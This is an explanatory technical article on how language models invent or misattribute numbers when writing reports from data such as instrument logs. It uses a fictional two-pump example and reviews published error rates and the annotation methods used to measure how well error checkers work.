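# Detecting invented or misattributed numbers in model-written technical reports

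## What a number in a report claims, and the ways it can be wrong

Data-to-text generation turns structured data, such as tables, records or time series, into prose. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) lists weather forecasts, game reports and chart captions among its products. Engineers traditionally built such systems from hand-written rules and templates. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) notes that a wrong number then meant a bug in the code or an error in the source data. Language models removed much of the manual work and can write fluent text about almost any table, but some of the numbers in that text are invented or taken from the wrong row, even when the source data is correct.

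Wrong numbers in a technical report matter because people act on what they read. A maintenance crew that reads about a hot bearing will go to the pump named in the report. Comparing the text with the data table isn't enough to find the errors, because a number can match a real reading and still be wrong, for example if the report attributes it to the wrong pump. Correct numbers also may not appear in the table.

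### Two pumps and twelve readings

A fictional example shows both difficulties. Two pumps run side by side, and each has three channels. A channel is one measured quantity from one instrument.

| Channel | 13:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A pressure (bar) | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Pump B pressure (bar) | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Pump A bearing temperature (°C) | 68.0 | 71.4 |
| Pump B bearing temperature (°C) | 64.1 | 64.9 |
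| Pump A flow (m³/h) | 415 | 412 |
| Pump B flow (m³/h) | 396 | 398 |

These readings include no vibration channel. A model uses them to write: "At 14:00 pump B's bearing stood at 71.4 °C, up 3.4 °C in an hour, with vibration at 6.2 mm/s. Combined flow was 810 m³/h."

Three of the four measurements are wrong, and the crew is already on its way to pump B. The 71.4 °C reading is from pump A; pump B's bearing was at 64.9 °C. The 3.4 °C rise is calculated correctly (71.4 − 68.0), but it is also pump A's, and pump B's bearing warmed by only 0.8 °C. The vibration figure is invented, although 6.2 appears in the table as pump A's pressure in bar at the same hour. The combined flow is correct (412 + 398 = 810). Someone who searched the table for the four numbers would find 71.4 and 6.2, which are both wrong in the report, but not 810, the only correct one.

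### What comes with the digits

In research on data-to-text generation, the standard unit for a fact in the source is the record, which *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) defines as a type, an entity and a value. In the paper's example, a basketball player's score has the type points, the entity Russell Westbrook and the value 50. One game in the paper's collection has 628 such records. Instrument data also need a time and a unit, because the same channel gives a different value every hour and the value means nothing without its unit. A record here is therefore one fact with four parts: channel, time, value and unit. The channel identifies both the entity ("pump A") and the type ("bearing temperature").

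People who extract measurements from scientific papers break each one into similar parts. A measurement has at least a value and a unit, according to *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), and the text around it may also name the thing measured, the property and any qualifiers. The annotation rules in *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) count an adjoining sign such as ">" or "~" as part of the number and exclude numerals that measure nothing, such as page numbers. By the same reasoning, an equipment tag like "P-101" is not a measurement, and neither is "14:00" in the pump report, although it gives the hour of every measurement after it.

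A stated number also carries a resolution, meaning how finely it divides the scale. "71.4 °C" implies a reading good to a tenth of a degree, and "about 71 °C" does not. (Everyday speech would call this precision, a word that has another job in the measurement of checkers, below.)

A derived number is a value calculated from records, such as a sum, difference, average or percentage change. "Up 3.4 °C in an hour" means the difference between two readings of one channel, an hour apart, and "combined" means a sum. The calculation has to match the wording. A combined flow of 811 m³/h would be a correct sum of the wrong readings, those from 13:00. Adding the two pressures correctly gives 12.0 bar, but this isn't a real pressure in the system, because the pressures of pumps running side by side do not add up. The average of pump A's two bearing readings is 69.7 °C, but a sentence that gave this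 as the temperature at 14:00 would be false.

Much of this information appears some distance from the number. The sentence about combined flow gives no time, so the reader has to take "14:00" from the sentence before. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) makes the general point that each sentence of a longer text needs an interpretation that fits its context. For the flow figure, that interpretation determines whether 810 or 811 is correct.

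### The kinds of error

Each line below contains one mistake, set against the pump readings.

| Kind of error | Instance | What is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | "Pump A's bearing stood at 73.9 °C at 14:00." | 71.4 °C; no reading or valid calculation gives 73.9 |
| Misattributed: channel | "Pump B's pressure was 6.2 bar at 14:00." | 5.8 bar; 6.2 is pump A's |
| Misattributed: time | "Pump A's flow was 415 m³/h at 14:00." | 412 m³/h; 415 is the 13:00 reading |
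| Misattributed: unit | "Pump A's pressure was 6.2 kPa at 14:00." | 6.2 bar, which is 620 kPa |
| Misattributed: entity | "The two pumps together delivered 398 m³/h at 14:00." | 810 m³/h; 398 is pump B alone |
| Wrongly calculated | "Pump A's bearing warmed by 4.4 °C in the hour." | 71.4 − 68.0 = 3.4 °C |
| Wrongly rounded | "Pump B's bearing stood at about 64 °C at 14:00." | 64.9 rounds to 65 °C |
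| Right number, wrong word | "Pump A's flow rose to 412 m³/h." | It fell, from 415 m³/h |

An invented number is a stated value that no record supports and no valid calculation from the records yields. A misattributed number is in the source, but the report attributes it to the wrong channel, time, unit or entity. Derived numbers can also be misattributed, as the 3.4 °C was. A miscalculated number can look the same as one made up outright, because neither is in the data. Only a plausible set of inputs suggests that the model was attempting arithmetic.

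Misattribution is also a known problem in other fields, such as finance. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) sorts the numeric errors in summaries of company reports into four types, and mentions a profit of 75 million that becomes a debt of 75 million. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about US company filings. The models tended to confuse entities when a question compared companies, and to mismatch periods and distort trends when a question followed one company over several years. The models were answering questions rather than writing reports, but to write a shift report that compares two pumps over two hours, a model must both keep entities separate and track changes over time.

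The error in the last row of the table is easy to overlook because the number itself is correct. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) mark up a basketball story in which Marc Gasol "scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies". Gasol did score 18, but a teammate scored 24, so "leading" is wrong. The same story also correctly reports 15 points for Isaiah Thomas, who played for the opposing team, but in a place where the reader will assume he played for the Grizzlies. Thomson and Reiter put such cases in a separate category, context errors, in which literally true wording leads the reader to a false conclusion.

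Whether to call the name or the number wrong can also be a matter of choice. Someone correcting the pump report could replace 71.4 and 3.4 with pump B's figures, or could change "pump B" to "pump A" and keep both numbers, though the vibration figure would still have to be removed. The error is the mismatch between name and number, so anyone who counts errors needs a rule for such cases.

Most of the literature calls all of these errors "hallucination", a word with too many meanings to be much use here. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucination into intrinsic, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Its example of the intrinsic kind is a text that gives a team's record of 18 wins and 5 losses as 18-4. The division is sound, but it doesn't separate invented numbers from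 misattributed ones. The 6.2 mm/s and the 73.9 °C in the table are both invented, but the first is extrinsic, because the data include nothing on vibration, and the second is intrinsic, because the data contain a different reading for that bearing at that hour.

Van Deemter refines the scheme by asking how each statement relates logically to the data. Suppose the data establish only that the temperature is above 22 °C. "Above 21" follows from that but gives less information. "Above 23" is too strong, "below 25" neither follows from the data nor conflicts with them, and "below 22" contradicts them. He assumes that Thomson and Reiter's scheme would label all four as incorrect numbers. That would be too harsh on the weak statement in instrument reports. "Pump A's bearing was above 70 °C at 14:00" follows from a reading of 71.4 °C and is a normal thing for an operator to write, so it counts as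 correct here. Omissions do not count as number errors either, since no short text can mention every reading.

Errors also differ in severity. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to datasets that treat hallucination as a yes-or-no property. In a summary of a medical consultation, he writes, falsely stating that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, while falsely stating that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Rounding 64.9 °C down to 64 is unlikely to hurt anyone unless an alarm limit lies between the two. Attributing a hot bearing to the wrong pump sends help to the wrong place and leaves the real fault unattended.

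### True to the data, or true in the world

So far, "wrong" has meant not supported by the table, but a number can also be false about the pumps themselves. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with world knowledge factuality, and a number can have either without the other. If pump B's thermometer reads five degrees low, a report that copies its 64.9 °C is faithful but false. If a technician had measured 6.2 mm/s on pump B with a handheld meter, the model's vibration figure would be true by luck but still have no basis in the data.

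Thomson and Reiter judge a statement by whether it is true in the real world, not by whether the system's data support it. One system they discuss wrote that the Suns would play next in Boston, although it had no information about upcoming games. They would not have marked this as an error if it had turned out to be true. Thomson and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. First, useful summaries contain likely inferences, such as that a Memphis Grizzlies home game took place in Memphis, and judging by the data alone would penalise all of them. Second, annotators who know the sport find it easier to check what really happened than to check what was in a file. Third, when a system can draw on databases, free-text notes or the internet, it is almost impossible to say what its data were.

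These arguments are good for basketball but apply poorly to instrument reports, although this is a judgement and not a measured result. An engineer needs to know whether anyone measured a vibration value, so a value that is merely likely doesn't help, and Thomson and colleagues accept that safety-critical texts may need a "probably". Readers can check who scored 24 points against public statistics, but the instrument's log is usually the only record of a bearing's temperature at 14:00. The argument about unknown data still applies, so whoever runs the system has to save everything the model received, including anything it fetched for itself, along with the finished text.

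*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found that faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers judged the output against external knowledge, and in eleven the standard was unclear.

From here on, a number is wrong if the supplied data do not support it, unless the text says it is using the other standard, whether the number is true. That standard comes up often because much of the evidence on checkers relies on Thomson and Reiter's labels. Under those labels, a program that flags every unsupported number raises a false alarm whenever a model guesses correctly.

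### How to score a check

Three measures describe how well a check works. Error recall is the share of errors that the check flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct numbers that it flags.

A check that flags any number whose digits are missing from the pump table flags 3.4 and 810 and passes 71.4 and 6.2. If each wrong number counts as one error, the check catches one of three errors, an error recall of 33%. One of its two flags is a real error, so its precision is 50%. The report contains only one correct measurement, and the check flags it, so the false-alarm rate is 100%.

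Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If a share *e* of all numbers is wrong, and a check has error recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = *e* × *r* / (*e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f*).

Suppose 50 numbers in 1,000 are wrong, and a check flags 80% of the wrong numbers and 4% of the correct ones. It raises 40 true flags and 38 false ones, so its precision is 51%. If a better model gets only 10 numbers in 1,000 wrong, the same check raises 8 true flags and about 40 false ones, and its precision drops to 17%. Precision measured on one model's reports therefore can't be assumed to hold for another's.

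Older papers use "recall" and "precision" in different ways. Wiseman and colleagues built a program that extracts facts from a generated text, and its reported recall, about 60%, is the share of the facts supported by the records that it extracts. Their "precision" of generated facts measures the text instead, as the share of extracted facts that agree with the data. Thomson and Reiter define recall as the share of human-marked errors that a checker detects. Of these measures, only Thomson and Reiter's recall lets an operator estimate how many bad numbers a checker will miss.

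## How often current models misstate numbers, and why

Published error rates for models that write from data range from about one wrong number in twenty to several errors in almost every text. The rates vary partly because older models did worse, and partly because the studies counted different things and gave the models different data to describe. Texts about long time series, the data most similar to an instrument log, had the highest error rates. None of the studies below used data from plant instruments, so applying their rates to a shift report requires justification.

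### Two results from 2024

Cao and colleagues had models summarize annual reports by US companies. Each model received the section in which management discusses the year's results, which averaged about 17,000 words and 480 numbers. Claude 2.0 and 2.1 included about 11 numbers in each summary, and GPT-4 about 6. The lead author checked the numbers in the summaries of 20 randomly chosen reports. The table gives each kind of error as a share of the numbers checked.

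| Kind of error | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Context mismatch | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |

The most common error for all three models was a context mismatch, in which a number applies to one thing in the source and another in the summary. This is close to misattribution. In one arithmetic error, a company's term loans of $300 million and $250 million became $600 million of loans in the summary. GPT-4 made no arithmetic errors, probably because it copied most of its numbers rather than calculating them.

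By these rates, between 4 and 5% of the numbers were wrong. The paper's text gives higher totals for two of the models (6.48% for Claude 2.0 and 5.74% for GPT-4), which do not match the sums of the rates by type. The percentages also correspond to only about 14 context mismatches and 4 fabricated numbers among roughly 620. The labels are debatable too. As an example of a context mismatch, the paper gives a summary that put marketplace subscriptions at 89% of a company's 2018 revenue. But the source sentence gives 89% of total revenue for both 2018 and 2017, which seems to support the summary.

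A better reason not to expect a 5% error rate in a shift report is that a model writing from an instrument log has no sentences to copy. More than half of the numbers in the company reports appear only in tables, yet only 8% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries, and 5% of those in GPT-4's, came from tables alone. The models took most of their numbers from sentences, where the description is next to the figure.

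The other result from 2024 looks far worse. Kasner and Dušek built Quintd, a benchmark of fresh data from public web services in five domains, and had language models describe the data. According to Song and colleagues, who later reran the test, Kasner and Dušek found at least one factual or semantic error in 76 to 86% of the texts written by small open models with 7 billion parameters.

The two studies' error rates are closer than they look, because one study counted wrong numbers and the other counted texts with any error. If 5% of numbers are wrong and the errors are independent, about 43% of summaries with 11 numbers contain at least one wrong number (1 − 0.95¹¹). Kasner and Dušek's figure also includes errors in words, such as a wrong description of the sky.

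### The same five domains in 2026

Song and colleagues published their rerun in August 2026, as part of a study on training small models. They prompted GPT-4.1 and several open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families to write 100 texts per domain. A judge model, GPT-5.1, then compared each text with its data and marked each error as a contradiction of the data, a claim the data could not confirm, a misleading statement or some other fault. They told it to accept rounded values and ignore omissions.

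The next table gives the share of texts with at least one contradiction or at least one unconfirmable claim. Input length is in tokens, the fragments of words and numbers that a model reads.

| Domain | Average input | Contradiction: GPT-4.1 | Contradiction: Qwen3-32B | Unconfirmable: GPT-4.1 | Unconfirmable: Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata entries | 122 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| Ice hockey games | 335 | 1% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
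| Phone specifications | 1,280 | 1% | 3% | 57% | 29% |
| Weather forecasts | 3,294 | 29% | 83% | 23% | 20% |
| Charts of one time series | 3,742 | 21% | 48% | 12% | 5% |

Both models rarely contradicted the data when the records were short and varied, though they often added something to it. Nearly all the contradictions were in the two time-series domains.

Averaged over the five domains, 60% of Qwen3-8B's texts had an error of some kind, compared with 53% for Qwen3-32B and 36% for GPT-4.1. Qwen3-8B is about the size of the models that Kasner and Dušek tested, which had error rates of 76 to 86%. Models of this size have therefore improved, although the judge has also changed. GPT-4.1 is older than the model that judged it, and newer models probably do better.

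The weather data deserve a closer look because they resemble an instrument log. Each input is a five-day forecast for one town, with temperature, pressure, cloud cover, wind speed and gusts at regular hours. The texts are short, about 125 tokens for the Qwen3 models, and still contained many errors:

| Model | Errors per text | Texts with any error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.53 | 92% |
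| Qwen3-8B | 3.37 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.98 | 97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.10 | 99% |

Song and colleagues print a sample forecast containing errors that a reader would have no reason to suspect from the text alone. It comes from the small model they selected as their best for weather, after extra training. The forecast gives the town of Goulding 7.77 °C with moderate rain on 3 January and 7.46 °C with overcast skies on 4 January. Both temperatures are in the data, but both are for 3 January, one at 12:00 and the other at 18:00. The forecast also gives 17.19 °C and heavy rain for 7 January, but the four readings for that day range from 10.37 to 16.6 °C, all with overcast skies.

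The error counts vary with who marks the errors. GPT-5.1 found 2.53 errors per weather text for Qwen3-32B and 4.98 for Gemma 3 27B, while a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 3.69 and 6.52. The paper gives no Gemini counts for GPT-4.1, so the best result in the table relies on a judge from the same developer. Three of the researchers also marked errors by hand in 48 weather texts, 12 from each of four systems. They found about 2.4 errors per text on average, while GPT-5.1 marked about 4.3 and Gemini about 6.0 in the same texts.

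People miss errors in long tables, and models flag things that are correct, so the true error rate could be anywhere in that range. The human and GPT-5.1 counts largely agreed on which systems were better and worse, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate. Operators can't use this table to determine how many errors to expect.

Errors per text also depend on how much a model writes. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B further on WebNLG, a collection of facts paired with human-written sentences. Its weather texts then grew from 126 to 767 tokens on average, and errors rose from 6.10 to 16.66 per text but fell from 4.8 to 2.2 per 100 tokens. A shift report that lists every channel will contain more errors than a two-line summary by the same model, even if each number is equally reliable. It therefore makes more sense to count errors per number.

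### Right peak, wrong year

The judges in that study counted every kind of factual error. In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at numbers. They had models write short captions for time series from 11 sources, on topics including air quality, road injuries, border crossings and farm output.

Two captions by LLaVA 1.6, an older open model, assign peaks in the data to the wrong year. An index of farm inputs in El Salvador peaked at 102.48 in 2017, but the caption gives the correct value for 2018. It also moves a dip from 2014 to 2016. A productivity index for Malawi peaked at 110.47 in 2017, but the caption dates the peak to 2014. These examples were chosen for illustration, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

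Newer models do much better on the values themselves. Zhou and colleagues extracted the statistics stated in captions and compared them with the true values. Practically every maximum and minimum stated by GPT-5.1 was correct, as were more than 99% of those stated by Gemini 3 Flash. Their means were correct 93% and 97% of the time, respectively, but their standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread, were correct only 52% and 72% of the time. By comparison, LLaVA 1.6 got 79% of maxima and 49% of means right. Even ChatTS 14B, a model built for time series, got only 70% of its maxima right.

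These scores are more lenient than an engineer would want, because a value counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true one. Pump A's bearing reached 71.4 °C, but a report that gave the maximum as 68.0 °C would pass, even though that was the reading an hour earlier and the crew needs to know about the warming since then. The scoring also checks only the value, so a caption with the right peak in the wrong year would get full marks. GPT-5.1's near-perfect results are therefore little evidence of how often it misattributes numbers.

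Another test in *CaTS-Bench* comes closer to it. The model receives a series of values and the time of the first one, and must pick the value at a given later time from several options. On series of only six values, GPT-5.1 answered 47% of questions correctly, and the other models between 33% and 57%. On long series, the models scored about 20% to 35%, which is near chance.

That result is surprising for a table-reading task, but the researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only questions that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, had answered wrongly. Each score also comes from just 75 questions. The models had to count forward from the first entry to find the right one, whereas most instrument logs give every reading its own timestamp, which should make the task easier. The result is a reason to keep those timestamps in the model's input rather than save space by giving only a start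 time and an interval.

### Many similar readings in a long input

Models probably misattribute numbers by taking the right kind of value from the wrong place. For example, a log of hourly readings over one day, for two pumps with three channels each, contains 144 numbers, and many of them would fit the same sentence.

The pattern across domains in the 2026 rerun fits this explanation, but it cannot fully separate the effect of many similar entries from that of length, because the time-series inputs are also the longest. The phone data help a little, since a phone specification is about ten times as long as a Wikidata entry, yet GPT-4.1 contradicted it in only 1% of texts. A phone has one battery capacity and one screen size, so there is little to confuse, whereas a forecast may have twenty temperatures. The charts have only two columns, date and value, and still produced contradictions in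 21% of GPT-4.1's texts, so one long column of values seems to be enough to cause errors.

Input length alone also appears to matter. Zhou and colleagues found that time lookup became less accurate for most models as the requested time moved further from the start of the series. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models inputs of only one to nine facts. A language model scored each text's faithfulness to its input from 1 to 5, and the two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96. Scores generally fell as the number of facts rose.

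A proper test would vary only the number of similar channels in one set of data, and none of these studies did that. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it is consistent. For instrument reports, it suggests giving the model only the channels and hours the report covers. It also suggests that checks on a report from a large plant log should focus on misattribution, because a model with hundreds of real readings to choose from is more likely to use the wrong one than to invent one.

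### Numbers the model has to work out, or does not have

Models report standard deviations less accurately than maxima in *CaTS-Bench* because they can copy a maximum from the data but have to calculate a standard deviation from all the values. When a model does this calculation while writing the sentence, without a calculator, the result is often wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also had a version of QwenVL write a short Python program that produced the caption, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Of the means in those captions, 98.5% were correct, against 50% when QwenVL wrote the captions directly. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the version that wrote programs had 32 billion parameters and the other had 7 billion. Still, size alone seems unlikely to have doubled the score, since the much larger step to GPT-5.1 raised it only to 93%.

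In the financial summaries, 86% of the numbers that Claude 2.0 wrote but that did not appear in the report came from rounding, differences or rates of change, rather than being made up. Such calculated numbers are useful to readers, but a model is more likely to get them wrong than numbers it copies.

Invented numbers seem to arise differently, when the text needs a value that the data do not contain. When Zhou and colleagues gave LLaVA 1.6 only the plot for El Salvador, without the numeric series, it still wrote a caption with exact figures, including an index of 90.5 for 2009 that is not in the data. In another experiment, they had a model write captions with and without metadata, meaning the units, place and dates of a series together with its precomputed statistics. The model wrote 49 of 50 captions accurately with the metadata, but only 5 of 50 without it. The researchers attributed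 the failures to invented values, unsupported context and misdescribed trends. Because the experiment removed the context and the statistics together, it does not show which mattered more.

Training can make a model state numbers more often without making them more accurate. After further training on captions that usually included a mean, Idefics 2 gave one in 96% of its captions, up from 14%, and the share of those means that were correct rose from 46% to 86%. LLaVA 1.6 received the same training, but its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Its caption about Malawi, which had contained no mean before the training, now gave a historical mean of 94.84, while the reference caption has 61.88. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training method encourages such errors because it penalizes a wrong number in the expected place less than a missing one. They give examples to support this explanation but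 no direct test.

By analogy, a report template could have the same effect as that training. If every shift report has a line for vibration and one pump has no vibration sensor, the easiest way to complete the text is to write a plausible number. The 6.2 mm/s in the pump report could have come about this way. A template should therefore allow "no reading", and whoever writes the instructions should check that the data covers everything they request. This would not stop all additions. In the 2026 rerun, 57% of GPT-4.1's phone descriptions contained a claim that could not be confirmed from the specifications, although nothing in the task required one.

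### Readings that look wrong

The last proposed cause is that a language model has learned a lot about which values are normal, so it might replace an abnormal value in a log with a likelier one. This is the most worrying cause for anyone who monitors equipment, because an abnormal value is often the reason someone needs the report.

Kochelka and colleagues designed their study, published in September 2026, to measure this effect. For each of a set of facts about Czech and Slovak places and people, they made a counterfactual version with a different name, date or number of the same type, and a fictional version with made-up entities. The models had to put all three versions into sentences, in four languages, without changing any details.

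Counterfactual inputs scored only 0.049 points lower than factual ones for faithfulness on the five-point scale, and fictional inputs only 0.030 lower. For the largest models, the counterfactual score was 4.92, against 4.94 for factual inputs. The true counterfactual penalty may be even smaller, because the judge model, Kimi K3, scored answers higher than human annotators did, by 0.35 points on factual inputs but only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. That 0.19-point gap is almost four times the size of the penalty, so the judge could have produced all of it. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty was 0.177, but its scores agreed less well with the human labels.

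The effect does occur in individual cases. The input for one text dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The same model rejected 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. The researchers then told the models to treat every input as authoritative and not to correct it, but average scores barely changed.

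The penalty was only about a twentieth of a point, which suggests that models don't regularly overwrite surprising data such as abnormal readings. But a small average penalty is also consistent with rare, serious failures. If the whole penalty came from texts that scored 1 instead of 5, about 1.2% of the counterfactual texts (0.049 ÷ 4) would have failed completely. For the largest models, the estimate would be lower, around 0.5%. Nothing in the study shows that the errors took this form, but at a rate of 0.5%, a plant with a thousand abnormal readings a year would have five reported as normal.

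It is also unclear how well the test matches the case of instrument readings. The researchers chose obscure local facts so that the models would be less likely to have memorised them, and the best model could tell factual, counterfactual and fictional inputs apart only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. A model that has not memorised the true date has no basis for correcting a false one. For pump A's bearing, there is no memorised value, only general information about how hot bearings run. The Kryl case may be the closest parallel, since the model rejected a value that seemed impossible, as it might reject a negative flow or a bearing temperature of 714 °C.

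An operator can test this by replacing some ordinary readings in saved logs with extreme ones, having the model write a report from each version, and comparing how often it states the original and altered readings correctly. Extreme readings are rare in normal operation, so a random sample of past shifts would contain too few of them to reveal the problem.

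## Labelling a test set and measuring recall on it

Measuring error recall requires a test set of reports in which people have marked every error they can find. The check then runs on the same reports, and the result depends heavily on the marking. If the annotators overlook an error, missing it doesn't lower the check's recall, and flagging it looks like a false alarm.

### Three annotators and 21 basketball stories

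Thomson and Reiter published a protocol in 2020 on which several later studies modelled their labelling. They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each candidate first marked up a story whose errors the researchers already knew, and had to find at least 70% of them. Of the 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three each marked all 21 stories in the test set.

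Three neural systems wrote the stories from game statistics, and the stories averaged 289 words. For each error, an annotator marked the wrong words, chose one of six categories and wrote a correction. The researchers then merged the three versions of the annotations by hand and kept the majority view, which gave 418 errors.

| Category | What it covers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Wrong numbers, in digits or words | 184 |
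| Name | People, teams, places, days of the week | 105 |
| Word | Any other wrong word, such as "leading" | 80 |
| Context | Wording that leads the reader to a false conclusion | 19 |
| Not checkable | Information missing or too slow to look up | 6 |
| Other | Anything else | 3 |
| No majority | The annotators chose different labels | 21 |

Each annotator received $8 per story, so three annotators cost about $30 per story with Amazon's fees. Each story also took half an hour of a researcher's time. Thomson and Reiter also tried using five annotators, which cost more and made little difference.

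Agreement on the category of error was 0.79 by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. All three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors. For another 42, one annotator marked nothing, in most cases apparently because they missed the error.

That pattern fits annotators who each miss about 9% of number errors. If they miss them independently, at least two of the three will overlook the same error about 2% of the time (3 × 0.09² × 0.91 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.023), so the majority vote will leave it out. The share of errors lost is probably larger, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for the others too. A check may well miss the same errors, so its measured recall can be higher than its true recall.

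Thomson and Reiter also estimated how many errors readers could tolerate. A published sports story would need fewer than one, and preferably 0.1 on average, while a medical report that supports clinical decisions would probably need fewer than 0.001. The three systems they tested made between 15 and 21 per story. These limits are their own judgement, and they gave none for industrial reports, but a report used to dispatch a crew to a hot bearing seems closer to the clinical case.

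The limits determine how much recall a check needs. GPT-4.1's weather texts contained an average of 0.76 errors each, by GPT-5.1's count. If staff corrected every error the check flagged, it would need 87% recall to reduce the rate to 0.1 errors per text, and about 99.9% to reduce it to 0.001.

A plant can use most of the protocol unchanged, but it should recruit annotators who know the instruments. Thomson and Reiter doubted that crowdworkers could annotate specialised texts such as medical ones, and the same is probably true of pump logs. The annotators should also judge each number against the saved data. This makes the "not checkable" category mostly unnecessary, because a measurement with no record, like the 6.2 mm/s of vibration, is an invented number.

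### One wrong name or several wrong numbers

An annotator can correct the pump report by changing all three wrong numbers (71.4, 3.4 and 6.2), or by changing "pump B" to "pump A" and removing only the vibration figure. The first correction gives a count of three errors, and the second gives two.

Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose the way of marking errors that gives the fewest mistakes. In their example, a sentence credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, so annotators mark one wrong name instead of two wrong numbers. Under the same rule, the pump report has two errors.

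The choice affects recall as well as the count, because a check that looks at numbers will flag the number and not the name. Under the matching rule in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy* (Reiter and Thomson, 2020), a flag counts as correct if it overlaps the marked words, even when the check has assigned the wrong category. A flag on "3.4" doesn't overlap a label on "pump B", so it would count as a false alarm.

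Thomson and Reiter tested an extraction program that usually reported several wrong numbers where the annotators had marked one wrong name. They counted these cases as matches by hand.

The table scores two checks in each of the three ways. The first is the earlier search for digits missing from the pump table, which flags 3.4 and 810. The second is an ideal number check, which flags 71.4, 3.4 and 6.2.

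| Scoring | Errors | Recall of the digit search | Recall of the ideal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong number is an error | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| Fewest corrections, flags must overlap the marked words | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Fewest corrections, flagged numbers can match a wrong name | 2 | 50% | 100% |

The digit search scores from 0% to 50% on the same sentence, depending on the labelling and matching rules. Under the rules in the middle row, even the ideal check loses half its recall, and two of its three flags count as false alarms. A published recall figure therefore means little without the rules used to calculate it.

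The rule also needs a way to settle ties. If "Pump B's pressure was 6.2 bar" gives another pump's reading, the annotator can fix it with one correction, to either the name or the number. For a later and larger set of stories, Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, told annotators to mark a name error rather than a number error in such cases. A single misattributed reading is then labelled as a name error, so recall for "number errors" measured on those labels leaves out many of the misattributed numbers that matter most in a plant.

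The rule is hard to apply to some sentences. One story described a Raptors player named "Dwyane Dragic", with 22 points and a string of other statistics. Two annotators changed him to Goran Dragic, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors in all. The third chose Lou Williams, a real Raptors player, which required fewer corrections to names and words but seven new numbers, for nine corrections in total. Under the rule, the version with seven corrections is the right one, but annotators can't easily check every possible repair of a long sentence to find the one with the fewest corrections.

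Instrument reports allow a simpler scheme. The annotator takes the names and times in the text as given, judges every number separately and writes down the correct value. Numbers that are wrong for the same reason share a tag. The pump report then has three wrong numbers but two mistakes, because 71.4 and 3.4 have the same tag. A plant can calculate recall both ways. The share of wrong numbers flagged shows how much a reader would still have to correct. The share of mistakes with at least one flag shows how often the reader gets any warning. None of these studies tested such a scheme, but it avoids the search for the shortest repair.

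### What cheaper labels are worth

At $30 a text, 1,000 reports would cost $30,000 to label. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested two cheaper sources of labels on weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test cost about $500 per 1,000 texts. For the same number of texts, the language model o3-mini cost $3.60 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $10.50.

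The researchers then inspected a sample of the annotations, including some from a task on spotting propaganda. They judged 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45% of the crowdworkers' to be correct. The next table covers only the descriptions of data, with 108 annotations from each source.

| Verdict | Language models | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48% | 45% |
| Partially correct | 13% | 4% |
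| Wrong category | 12% | 16% |
| Incorrect | 24% | 29% |
| Undecidable | 3% | 6% |

Someone who only wants to know where the problems are can also accept annotations that are partially correct or in the wrong category. That brings the models to 73% and the crowdworkers to 65%. The models varied a lot. Only 1 of 18 annotations by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was plainly incorrect, compared with 10 of 18 by GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and current ones probably do better.

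These percentages can't be applied directly to wrong numbers. The researchers sampled each model's annotations equally from six categories, including repetition and awkward phrasing, so only a sixth of the sample concerned contradictions of the data. Their inspection also measured how many marks were right, but recall depends on how many errors went unmarked. The model annotations that the researchers judged correct overlapped only partly with the crowdworkers' marks (51% of characters, ignoring the category), so the crowdworkers had probably missed quite a few real errors.

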